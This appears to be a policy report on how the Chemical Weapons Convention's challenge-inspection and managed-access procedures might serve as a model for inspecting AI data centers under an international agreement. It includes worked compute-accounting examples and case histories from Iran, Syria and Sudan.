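# Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspections and managed access as a model for inspecting AI data centers

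## Chemical weapons inspections and AI data centers: the background

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. It entered into force in April 1997, and almost every state now belongs to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes about 100 inspectors, who visit weapons depots, destruction plants and civilian chemical factories.

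A member of the Convention that suspects another of cheating can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. Since the site might be a military base or a company's laboratory, the treaty's negotiators gave the accused state ways to protect secrets unrelated to the accusation. An international agreement on AI would face a similar problem, because foreign inspectors would need to check what a data center has been used for, and its owner would need to be sure that they did not leave with the AI model inside it. The Convention offers a detailed procedure for resolving this kind of conflict, but it is untested because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

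### Three kinds of inspection

Most OPCW inspections are routine. Each member declares its chemical weapons sites, along with civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors visit to confirm that the declaration is true. The Convention sorts the chemicals that most need watching into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that industry uses more widely. Schedule 2 plants get at least 48 hours' notice of a visit, and Schedule 3 plants get at least 120. OPCW's *Three Types of Inspections*, a fact sheet last revised in October 2014, reports a total of more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 states between April 1997 and June 2014.

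These visits are cooperative. Inspectors check a declaration rather than look for wrongdoing, and the Convention limits how often they can come. For plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals or unlisted ones, the annual limit for each state is three inspections plus a number equal to 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year.

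A challenge inspection starts when one member state (the requesting state) accuses another (the inspected state) of breaking the Convention at a named site and asks the OPCW to clarify whether it has. The site need not have been declared. This matters because a state is unlikely to declare a secret weapons plant.

The remaining kind of inspection is the investigation of alleged use, for cases where someone may have attacked with chemical weapons. A state can trigger one through a challenge request, or by asking the OPCW for assistance after an attack on itself. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* allows the team to enter any area that the attack could have affected, as well as hospitals and refugee camps. The team may take blood and soil samples, interview victims and attend autopsies. OPCW staff did similar work in Syria in 2013, under a United Nations investigation because Syria had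 not yet joined the Convention, and the investigators concluded that someone had used chemical weapons there.

The challenge inspection is the closest of the three to inspecting a suspected AI cluster. Its central procedure is managed access, in which the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate how much access the inspectors get to each part of the site. The state may shield sensitive things unrelated to the accusation, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that they have no part in the suspected violation.

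### Inside an AI data center

From the outside, an AI data center looks like a large warehouse with its own electrical substation and rows of cooling equipment. The most important part of the computers inside is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). It performs enormous numbers of multiplications at once and has very fast memory packed beside it. A server is a metal case that holds several of these chips, commonly eight, and an ordinary processor that sends them work. Servers slide into racks, cabinets somewhat taller than a person.

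Cables and switches join the racks into an internal network, which lets the chips train a large model together. During training, each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The chips must then pool their results before any of them can continue, and they repeat this cycle many thousands of times. Answering users' questions puts much less strain on the network, because a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and work independently of the others. The building's external links carry far less data than the internal network.

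Separate racks of disks store the data that must be kept when the chips switch to another job. Power and cooling equipment fills much of the remaining space, because nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat.

The worked examples use an invented site. The example cluster has 256 racks with 64 AI chips each, or 16,384 chips in all. Each server holds eight chips, so there are eight servers per rack and 2,048 in the hall. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site needs about 25 megawatts.

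The owner's secrets are in several places in this hall. The most valuable are usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. During training, the weights are split across the memory of many chips, and the software periodically saves a complete copy, called a checkpoint, to storage. The training data is also in storage. The code runs on the servers, with master copies on the developer's own systems, which may be in another city. A few management machines hold the logs of which job ran on which chips and for how long.

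A model with one trillion weights takes thousands of chips weeks or months to train, but its weights fill only two terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model without having to train it. The owner may never learn of the copy and has no way to get it back. Code poses a different danger, because a skilled visitor who reads the right page can memorize a new training method.

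Even the logs reveal how much computation a developer uses and when. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes this as a tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspectors would first want basic facts, such as a site's location and computing capacity. The board considers the tradeoff sharpest where such facts could reveal other strategic information.

### What an AI agreement might forbid

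How much inspectors need to see depends on the rule they are enforcing. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect an agreement to target two main violations: unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training.

States might agree to declare every data center above a certain size, or to keep clusters below a ceiling. Inspectors would then need to check whether a building holds AI chips, how many, and whether the number matches the declaration. This work is fairly simple, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it could begin at once, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Finding a hidden site is harder. Wasil and colleagues list heat, power use and customs records as possible clues, along with ways to evade detection,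 such as building underground or placing the data center inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, partly because so few companies make them.

A rule could also cover the wiring. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The outside links could carry text answers to users but would be too slow for the constant exchange of data that training requires. The example cluster would divide into 128 such groups of two racks each. Inspectors could check this rule without knowing anything about the model, but they would have to examine cables and switches and make sure nobody rewired the hall after they left.

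A limit on training is more demanding. The usual proposal is a ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations that go into one model. Suppose that the ceiling is 10^25 operations, roughly what Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful systems of 2024, and that each chip in the example cluster sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then:

- one forbidden training run takes 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours;
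- the whole cluster, at 16,384 chip-hours per hour, reaches that total in just under 18 days;
- over 90 days the cluster has about 35.4 million chip-hours to spend, so a forbidden run would fill roughly a fifth of them.

Counting chips shows only that the site could have broken the rule. To clear the site, inspectors would have to learn what the chips did, and the owner would have to account for a little over 80 percent of the chip-hours in those 90 days to show that too few remained for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting and consider the argument hard to make convincingly. Wasil and colleagues add that a visit to a data center could probably expose a forbidden training run only if the chips kept some form of activity log. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together, so inspecting any one of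 them would reveal only part of the total.

Some agreements might ban certain kinds of training regardless of size, such as training on particular data or with particular algorithms. The most direct way for inspectors to check compliance is to read the data and the code, which is what the owner least wants them to do. Studying the finished model would not help them much. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and that current techniques cannot reliably prove a model's inner workings to an outsider.

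An AI treaty would also need someone to employ its inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), written for the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, examines 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members relied on an organisation's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. The paper concludes that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, and it uses the OPCW as the institutional model.

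As of December 2026, no international agreement of this kind existed. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government explained how it would work. The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a broader, multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

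### Chemicals and chips as evidence

A sample from a chemical plant can come close to settling whether the plant is making chemical weapons. If a laboratory finds sarin in the pipes of a factory that supposedly makes pesticides, the state has a great deal to explain, even though nobody has read the company's production records. Routine inspections of ordinary chemical plants also rely on such tests. Their particular aim is to verify that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, which inspectors can do with a yes-or-no test that keeps the company's recipes secret.

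Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same GPU cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. AI inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than check whether a substance is present. Some older inspection procedures never required that kind of judgment.

The contrast is real but slightly overstated, because toxic chemicals can also have lawful uses. The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Even Schedule 1 chemicals are lawful in small amounts at declared facilities. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now commonly used to make plastics. OPCW inspectors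 therefore already deal with the dual-use problem, but they have the advantage of a short list of substances whose presence in the wrong place is very nearly proof of a violation.

Some AI rules would not require inspectors to judge what is dangerous. If a rule covers hardware, the chips themselves can be the evidence, and finding 16,384 of them in a building that a state never declared would be about as strong a sign of a violation as finding sarin in a pesticide factory. A limit on training compute also avoids judgments about danger, because inspectors would only need to establish how much compute was used. But they would have to do so after the fact. Chemical production can leave residue in pipes and soil after it stops, while a chip's memory keeps nothing of a finished job once the next one has overwritten it. The remaining evidence is the logs, checkpoints and power readings, all of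 which the owner keeps and could alter or delete. The checkpoints would best show what the cluster trained, but they contain the model weights themselves.

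## Requesting an inspection

A state does not need proof to request a challenge inspection, because the inspection is meant to supply the facts. Article IX of the Convention extends the right to places another member controls outside its own territory, such as military bases abroad. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States should have used this right in 2018 instead of bombing suspected weapons sites. He notes that the threshold is low, since a state only has to raise a question about another's compliance. However, the state must keep to matters the Convention covers, explain its suspicion and refrain from unfounded requests.

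### What the request contains

The detailed rules are in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which appears online as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Before filing anything, a state may ask the Director-General whether the Technical Secretariat could act immediately. It then sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time, with at least the following information:

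- the state to be inspected, and the host state if the site lies in a third country;
- the point of entry;
- the size and type of the site;
- the suspected violation, including the treaty provisions at issue, the circumstances and the information behind the suspicion;
- the name of the requesting state's observer.

The Director-General must acknowledge the request within one hour, check that it is complete and, if necessary, help the requesting state fix it. The Director-General cannot reject a request on the grounds that the suspicion seems weak. Once the request is complete, preparations begin.

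The list deliberately omits the site's location. The requesting state can withhold it until shortly before the Director-General has to pass it on, at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop where 28 experts worked through a fictional case in which the United States files its request on a Monday morning and names the factory only early on Tuesday. This secrecy is limited because the request names the accused state, which receives a copy at once if it sits on the Executive Council. Tucker adds that a state with something to hide already knows where it is.

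When the requesting state names the site, it must be as specific as possible. It should give a reference point with coordinates to the nearest second (about 30 metres on the ground) and a diagram of the requested perimeter. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and must not cut through existing security fences. If the perimeter breaks these rules, the inspectors redraw it.

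The coordinates of a large AI site should not be hard to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are. Knowing what happens inside them is harder. Greengarden argues that the intelligence behind the 2018 missile strike on Syria's Barzah research center would easily have supplied the coordinates for an inspection request. Yet OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in the previous year and seen no violations of the Convention.

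The Director-General turns the request into a mandate, the written instructions for the inspection team. The mandate must conform to the request, and the inspectors may collect only facts that bear on the suspected violation. A badly worded request can therefore prevent them from collecting the facts they need.

### No right of refusal

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the duty to accept a challenge inspection as unconditional. It contrasts this with the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, which let states refuse such inspections.

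The idea of challenge inspections came from a draft treaty, document CD/500, that Vice-President George Bush presented in Geneva for the United States in April 1984. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* describes its central demand as inspections at any time and any place, with no right of refusal, and says this shocked other governments. Until then, states had monitored arms control treaties from a distance, with satellites and spies. The United States and the Soviet Union did not begin even routine inspections on each other's soil until 1988.

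The final treaty kept the ban on refusing inspections but softened it by giving the inspected state the right to manage what inspectors see and the Executive Council a narrow power to cancel an inspection.

A rule against refusing inspections makes refusal a violation, though it can't force a government to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in its own right, and that other states could presume the refusing state was hiding something worse. This would be especially useful for AI, since a right to refuse or even delay an inspection would give the data center's owner time to delete logs and files.

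### The vote to stop an inspection

The Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. The decision requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, and neither the requesting nor the inspected state may take part.

Stopping an inspection requires a three-quarters majority of the Council's 41 members, which means 31 votes. The threshold stays at 31 even if the two states in dispute are both on the Council and cannot vote, so nine of the remaining 39 members can let the inspection proceed by voting against stopping it, abstaining or staying away. Tucker notes that many representatives are based in Brussels rather than The Hague and might struggle to arrive, or to get instructions from their governments, within 12 hours. If the Council fails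 to meet, the inspection goes ahead.

The distribution of seats makes a request even harder to block. Western Europe and a few other states, including the United States, hold ten of the 41 seats. If the United States asked to inspect a Council member from another region, the other nine Western members could prevent the Council from blocking the request, even if everyone else voted to block it.

According to the US government's analysis, the rule was a compromise. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether to allow each inspection, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. If the developing countries had prevailed, the requesting state would presumably have had to win the Council's normal majority for matters of substance, which is two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. With both disputing states excluded, 12 members could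 have prevented an inspection by abstaining or being absent.

A group large enough to deny approval is realistic. The Washington think tank FDD (2021) analysed the voting of the OPCW's 193 members and counted 27 that tend to side with Russia and 38 that frequently abstain, together about a third of the membership. If they held the same share of the Council's seats, they would have about 14, more than enough to deny approval. Some of the abstainers might vote differently in a grave case, and FDD thinks Washington could win many of them over. But the requesting state would have to persuade them before any inspector could leave.

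The Convention's rule therefore favours the accuser, even one with few allies, whereas requiring approval first would favour the accused, particularly a powerful state whose allies need only abstain. The developing countries still had reason to worry, because a large state can use an unfounded request to embarrass a small one, and the small state would need 31 votes to prevent it. Its main remedy comes later, when the Council can consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and should pay some of the costs.

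An AI agreement might begin with only a handful of states, so it could not simply copy the three-quarters vote needed to block a request. On a council of seven, three-quarters means six votes, but if both disputing states had seats, only five members could vote, and the council could never block a request, however frivolous. On a council of eight, all six remaining members would have to vote to block it. A small council would need a different threshold, or a panel of outsiders to screen requests.

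### Whether states must consult first

Members of the Convention have argued for decades about whether a state must talk to the country it suspects before requesting an inspection. Paragraph 2 of Article IX says that states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve doubts by exchanging information, but "without prejudice to the right of any State Party to request a challenge inspection".

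The disagreement became public at the Convention's first review conference in 2003, according to Mathews's chapter on the meeting. Britain announced that it would not wait for consultations if its concerns were serious and urgent enough. China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that includes Iran, wanted challenge inspections to be a last resort and part of a consultation process. The conference could not settle the matter, and its final document repeated the treaty's wording.

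Mathews thinks the text clearly allows a state to request an inspection without consulting first. The US government reads it the same way, and the wording supports this reading. The treaty says that states "should" try to consult first, but that they "shall" answer another state's questions within 10 days. The phrase "last resort" does not appear in Article IX.

The opposing view has some historical and practical support. In *Inspections on Request*, written while he was a technical adviser to the British delegation, Cooper (1990) recalled that negotiators had originally thought of challenge inspections as dramatic measures of last resort. Many suspicions also have innocent explanations, and the United States told the 2003 conference that its informal consultations had often been very successful.

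Consultation takes time, though. If a state sends its questions through the Executive Council, one round can take 12 days: one to forward them, ten for the reply and one to pass it back. The example cluster needs just under 18 days for a forbidden training run. Even a direct exchange with a 10-day deadline would give the owner time to complete more than half of such a run and remove evidence from the logs. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring a state to preserve a site's records from the moment another state asks about it. The rule would not stop a determined cheat, but missing records would be a violation that inspectors could establish without seeing a model.

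### The observer

No citizen of the requesting or inspected state can serve on the inspection team. But the requesting state may send an observer, either one of its own citizens or someone from a third country. The inspected state should normally accept the observer but may refuse. If it does, the final report must record the refusal.

Throughout the inspection, the observer can talk to the requesting state's embassy, and the inspectors must share their findings with the observer. The observer may also make recommendations, which the team is free to ignore. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees beyond the perimeter. The requesting state pays for the observer's stay.

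Participants in Tucker's workshop considered the observer important for credibility, because the accuser is more likely to trust an inspection that its own representative has watched. But an observer works for a government and does not have the inspectors' duty to protect confidential information. In one British practice inspection, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information.

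The risk of spying would be greater at an AI site, because a useful observer would have to understand AI training and would therefore know which of a competitor's secrets to look for. The inspected state might find it easier to accept an engineer from a third country. It could also keep the observer in a briefing room, where the inspectors would report on chip counts and logs, but the accuser would then have to trust the inspectors' account of the data hall.

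### A request against the example cluster

Wasil and colleagues propose short-notice inspections of data centers, modeled on the OPCW's inspections. Suppose State A and State B have joined an AI agreement that provides for such inspections. The agreement requires members to declare any training run of more than 10^25 operations and to obtain permission for it in advance. State A suspects that State B has secretly carried out such a run on the example cluster.

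The evidence might come from several places, and State A could not safely publish all of it:

| Evidence | What it could suggest | What State A could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | A large hall with its own substation, giving off heat day and night | Commercial images, instead of sharper ones from its own satellites |
| Power use | A steady load of about 25 megawatts, which fits 16,384 busy chips | Public grid data or an estimate, but no readings from a hacked utility |
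| Chip records | Delivery of thousands of AI chips to the site | Sales and export records from its own companies |
| A whistleblower | What the chips were running, and when | The general claim, without details that only a few employees knew |
| A failed hardware check | Chips or activity that do not match State B's declaration | The full result, if both states had agreed to the device |

Images, power readings and chip records could show that State B has a large, busy cluster, but not what the cluster is computing. The power estimate is also uncertain. Scher and Thiergart warn that such estimates become difficult when a data center mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with other types of chips.

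A whistleblower could fill this gap. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. Disclosure is dangerous because perhaps a dozen people would know the exact dates of a secret run. A failed hardware check would put nobody at risk, and an agreement could let it trigger an inspection automatically. But a device can fail for innocent reasons, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around many such devices until the technology improves.

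State A would not have to reveal everything it knew. The US government interprets "all appropriate information" as excluding sensitive intelligence. In Tucker's fictional case, the United States has a tip from an American doctor, an intercepted phone call between plant managers and infrared images of unusual work at night, but the inspection mandate mentions only a report by a US citizen and photographs. The workshop also expected the observer to give the inspectors further information in confidence. Disclosing little evidence might lose State A some sympathy on the Council, but under the Convention's rule it would not need to win a vote.

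State A's request could then read:

- **State to be inspected:** State B. There is no host state.
- **Point of entry:** the international airport in State B's capital.
- **Size and type of site:** a data center with one main hall, about 16,000 AI chips and a power supply of about 25 megawatts.
- **Suspected violation:** between 1 June and 29 August, State B used this site to train an AI model with more than 10^25 operations, without the declaration and permission that the agreement requires.
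- **Information behind the suspicion:** commercial thermal images, export records for the chips and a report from a person with knowledge of the site.
- **Observer:** a named computer engineer from State C.

The coordinates and perimeter would follow. The perimeter should include the hall, the substation and any separate storage building. It could not include the developer's offices in another city, even if the master copies of the logs were there. Tucker notes that a requested perimeter must be a single continuous line, so State A would have to file another request for the offices or rely on State B to produce the records.

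The description of the violation includes a site, a period, a quantity and a rule, so inspectors can work out which facts would settle the matter. If State B can reliably account for 30 million of the cluster's 35.4 million chip-hours in those 90 days, the remaining 5.4 million are too few for the alleged run, which needs about 6.9 million. If it can account for only 25 million, the remaining 10.4 million are enough for the run, and the suspicion is unresolved.

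These figures assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At 6 × 10^14, the unexplained 5.4 million chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run after all. State A should include its assumed speed in the request so that the inspectors know to check the chip model and test the assumption. If State A suspects that several sites trained the model together, it should accuse State B of using this site for part of the run. Otherwise, State B could truthfully clear this site while the violation continued across the others.

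Suppose State A had written instead that State B was "developing dangerous AI" at the site. The inspectors would not know what to count or which dates to examine, and they might have to study the model itself to reach a conclusion. State B would also find it harder to protect its secrets, since managed access lets it shield only what is unrelated to the accusation, and almost everything in the hall has some relation to "dangerous AI". If the accusation is about the amount of computation, State B can argue that the model weights are irrelevant, as long as it can account for the chip-hours another way. That argument is weaker against an accusation of training on forbidden data, however carefully State A words it, because the data itself is the evidence.

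## Why no state has ever requested one

In July 2025 the OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). No one had formally requested an investigation of alleged use either. No request for a challenge inspection appears in news coverage through late November 2026, and one would be hard to hide because it goes to the whole Council.

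Governments have often accused other members of breaking the Convention, sometimes in public and for decades. Iran, Syria and Sudan are the clearest cases in which an accuser could have requested a challenge inspection and did not.

### Iran

By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Iran had denied it. Tucker notes that the United States never tried to resolve the dispute with a challenge inspection. Cuba had accused the United States of violations at its Guantanamo Bay base, and that accusation led to no inspection either.

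The US government did not object to the procedure. In January 2002 John Bolton, then its senior arms control official, said in Geneva that challenge inspections might "in some cases be the most appropriate mechanism" for settling such concerns. The accusation was still unresolved in July 2025, when the United States (2025) told the Council that it considered Iran's non-compliance ongoing and had raised serious concerns since 2018.

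### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared a stockpile, and the OPCW oversaw its destruction. But the Technical Secretariat kept reporting that the declaration was incomplete, and it documented further chemical attacks. For the next eleven years, any member could have demanded an inspection of a site that Syria had left out.

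Between President Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024 and November 2025, inspectors visited 15 suspected sites and thought that Syria should have declared at least two of them, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Documents and interviews confirmed that Assad's government had deliberately left important parts of its chemical weapons programme out of its declarations. More than 100 locations may have played a part in the programme, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). A sample from one undeclared location contained a chemical warfare agent. Of the 26 questions the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declarations since 2014, only seven had been answered by March 2026.

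A challenge inspection might still have missed all this. Inspectors in 2025 had a cooperative government, former weapons scientists to interview and tens of thousands of pages of records. A state requesting an inspection in 2016 would have had to pick the right site from the outside.

### Sudan

Sudan's army has been at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. In May 2025 the US government announced its finding that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024, and it imposed sanctions in June, according to its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. France 24 later reported that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine on a military base and an oil refinery in September 2024. Chlorine is a common water-treatment chemical that damages the lungs if inhaled. Sudan denies using it as a weapon.

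Mauritania, Chad and Benin sought clarification from Sudan through a milder procedure in Article IX, which lets a member ask the Executive Council to obtain clarification from another member. The Council noted their requests and Sudan's answers in July 2025 and has kept the matter open since, according to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

In March 2026 the Director-General told the Council that the OPCW had received no "sufficiently substantiated request for additional activities" in Sudan and could not act on its own initiative. A request for a challenge inspection would have needed less substantiation, because the Director-General checks only that it is complete. At the same meeting the US delegation asked Sudan to declare its production facilities and munitions. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), the delegation also threatened to reconsider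 the US approach to Sudan's seat on the Council but did not mention a challenge inspection.

In July, Sudan's national committee reported that it had found no evidence of chemical weapons at the places it examined. The US ambassador replied that a domestic inquiry was no substitute for independent verification and called on Sudan to give the OPCW "unhindered, transparent access" (Flatoff 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). The United States had the right to demand access through a challenge inspection, but it asked Sudan to grant access voluntarily.

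Sudan's government also complained that Washington had "failed to invoke" the Convention's procedures and had ignored invitations to send American experts, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations*. It had made a similar complaint after the original US finding, as Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports. Later in July it said it was ready to cooperate with OPCW verification, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). The United States could have tested that offer by requesting a challenge inspection.

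The case for a challenge inspection in Sudan became stronger on 5 September 2026, when the Washington Post described documents and images that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and to two sites where Sudan allegedly made and tested them. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) summarises the investigation. Middle Eastern security officials supplied the material, which is a reason for caution, but more than two dozen officials, inspectors and other experts the newspaper consulted found it credible. They said that only access to the sites and witnesses could settle the matter. A separate team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi and found credible evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals, but not enough to conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons.

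Former OPCW staff then called for an international investigation. The National noted that any member could start one by requesting a challenge inspection, although the experts it quoted did not ask for that procedure by name. In October, an African NGO forum urged Sudan to open its sites to inspectors (The National, *African NGO forum urges Sudan to open sites to chemical weapons inspectors*, 2026).

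No such request came to light at the OPCW's annual conference in late November. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said her organisation had offered Sudan technical help in investigating the stockpile reports, and she asked members to share what they knew, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Sudan's delegation replied that its own committee was already checking the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). The conference also approved a list of African Council members that omits Sudan, whose seat ends in May 2027. The omission may have been a rebuke, though Rwanda lost its seat at the same time.

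### What states used instead

Over the past decade, members have sent OPCW teams to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain without using the challenge procedure. In Syria, the Council's September 2013 decision came close to replacing that procedure by letting inspectors visit any site that a member linked to the Syrian program, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. The Council later ordered regular inspections of specific sites, including the Barzah research center.

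Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014, with Syria's agreement, to establish whether attacks had involved toxic chemicals. In 2018 the members created a second team to identify the attackers, but Assad's government never let it in, and it did not enter Syria until February 2025. In January 2026 the team's report appeared on an October 2016 chlorine attack that injured 35 people.

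Ukraine has relied on technical assistance visits, in which a state asks the OPCW for expert help on its own territory. Ukrainian investigators collected grenades and soil near the front, and two laboratories independently found CS, a tear gas that the Convention bans as a method of warfare. The Director-General stressed that Ukraine had asked only for help identifying the chemicals, and the visits were not meant to establish who had used them.

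European governments also chose a milder procedure against Russia. In February 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a South American frog. They sent Russia a joint clarification request through the Council in March, and Russia answered eight days later. The Council's chairperson distributed France's May follow-up note on this exchange as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

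| Procedure | Who starts it | Where inspectors can go |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | Any member, through the Council | Nowhere; the accused state answers in writing |
| Technical assistance visit | A state that wants help | Places on that state's own territory |
| Fact-Finding Mission | The Director-General, with Syria's agreement | Places in Syria that the government opens to it |
| Council-mandated inspection | The Council, normally with 28 of 41 votes | Sites that the Council's decision covers |
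| Challenge inspection | Any member, alone | Any site in the accused state |

All the alternatives depend on cooperation from the Council or the inspected state, which can be slow. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat asked the Syrian government, which the OPCW considered cooperative, to keep them in place. Both sides then postponed the inspectors' visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

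### Why accusers hold back

Tucker expected politics, the need to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory inspection to influence any decision to request a challenge inspection. Protecting sources may matter in Iran's case, where an accuser might have to reveal how it knew which building to search. It explains much less about Sudan after September 2026, because a state could have based its request on the Washington Post's report.

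Retaliation is a plausible worry for the United States, which has many military laboratories and chemical plants that Iran could ask to inspect. But Benin and Mauritania have few such sites, and they too asked Sudan questions without requesting an inspection. Chad may have had other reasons for restraint, since it shares a long border with Sudan, which is at war.

A state's powerful allies can't easily stop an inspection, because blocking one takes 31 Council votes. Russia was only an observer at the Council in March 2026, when the five European states sent their questions about Navalny. An ally's protection matters more after an inspection, when the Council decides what to do about the findings. Even then, Russia's support for Assad didn't stop the members from suspending some of Syria's rights in the OPCW in April 2021. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* describes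 how the Council restored them only in July 2026, under the new government.

The embarrassment of accusing another state also explains little about why the United States has never requested an inspection, since it publicly accused both Iran and Sudan and sanctioned Sudan. But the procedure itself may carry a stigma, and a first request looks more drastic with each year that passes without one. Bolton complained that some members treated a challenge inspection as an abuse of political power, and the long dispute over whether states must consult before requesting one reflects the same attitude.

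The fear of finding nothing fits these cases better. Suppose an accuser is 90 percent sure of a violation, but inspectors would find proof of a real violation only half the time. Out of 100 such inspections, 45 would produce proof and 55 would not. The accused state would be guilty in 45 of those 55, but it could present the result as an acquittal.

These numbers are invented, but Sudan shows why the risk is real. Chlorine has ordinary uses, so a tank of it proves little, and an army can move munitions before inspectors arrive. The United States had already announced its conclusion and imposed sanctions under its own law. Confirming that conclusion would have helped it persuade others, but a report without proof would have weakened the case for the sanctions. The US statements of November 2025 and March 2026 do not explain why it requested no inspection, so this explanation rests on incentives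 rather than anything officials have admitted.

The availability of substitutes explains well why no member requested a challenge inspection in Syria, where a Council decision already opened suspected sites and teams investigated attacks. Substitutes explain the lack of requests for Iran and Sudan less well, because no OPCW substitute gave inspectors access to suspected sites there. The United States seems to have used sanctions and public statements instead.

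An AI agreement would offer fewer substitutes for challenge inspections. A country that suffers a chemical attack can invite experts to examine patients, soil and shell fragments. A secret training run injures nobody at the time and leaves nothing on another country's territory, so there would be no equivalent of Ukraine's technical assistance visits. That could push states towards challenge inspections, but they would also have stronger reasons to hold back. The states most likely to accuse others would have large clusters of their own that another state could ask to inspect, and inspectors would be more likely to find nothing because chips keep no residue of a finished job.

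### Whether an unused right deters

Supporters of challenge inspections can reply that the lack of requests proves little, because the right to request an inspection may discourage violations. A government that might have to open any building at short notice has a reason not to build a secret weapons plant. Tucker describes the inspections as a safety net for this purpose, and Bolton called them a deterrent.

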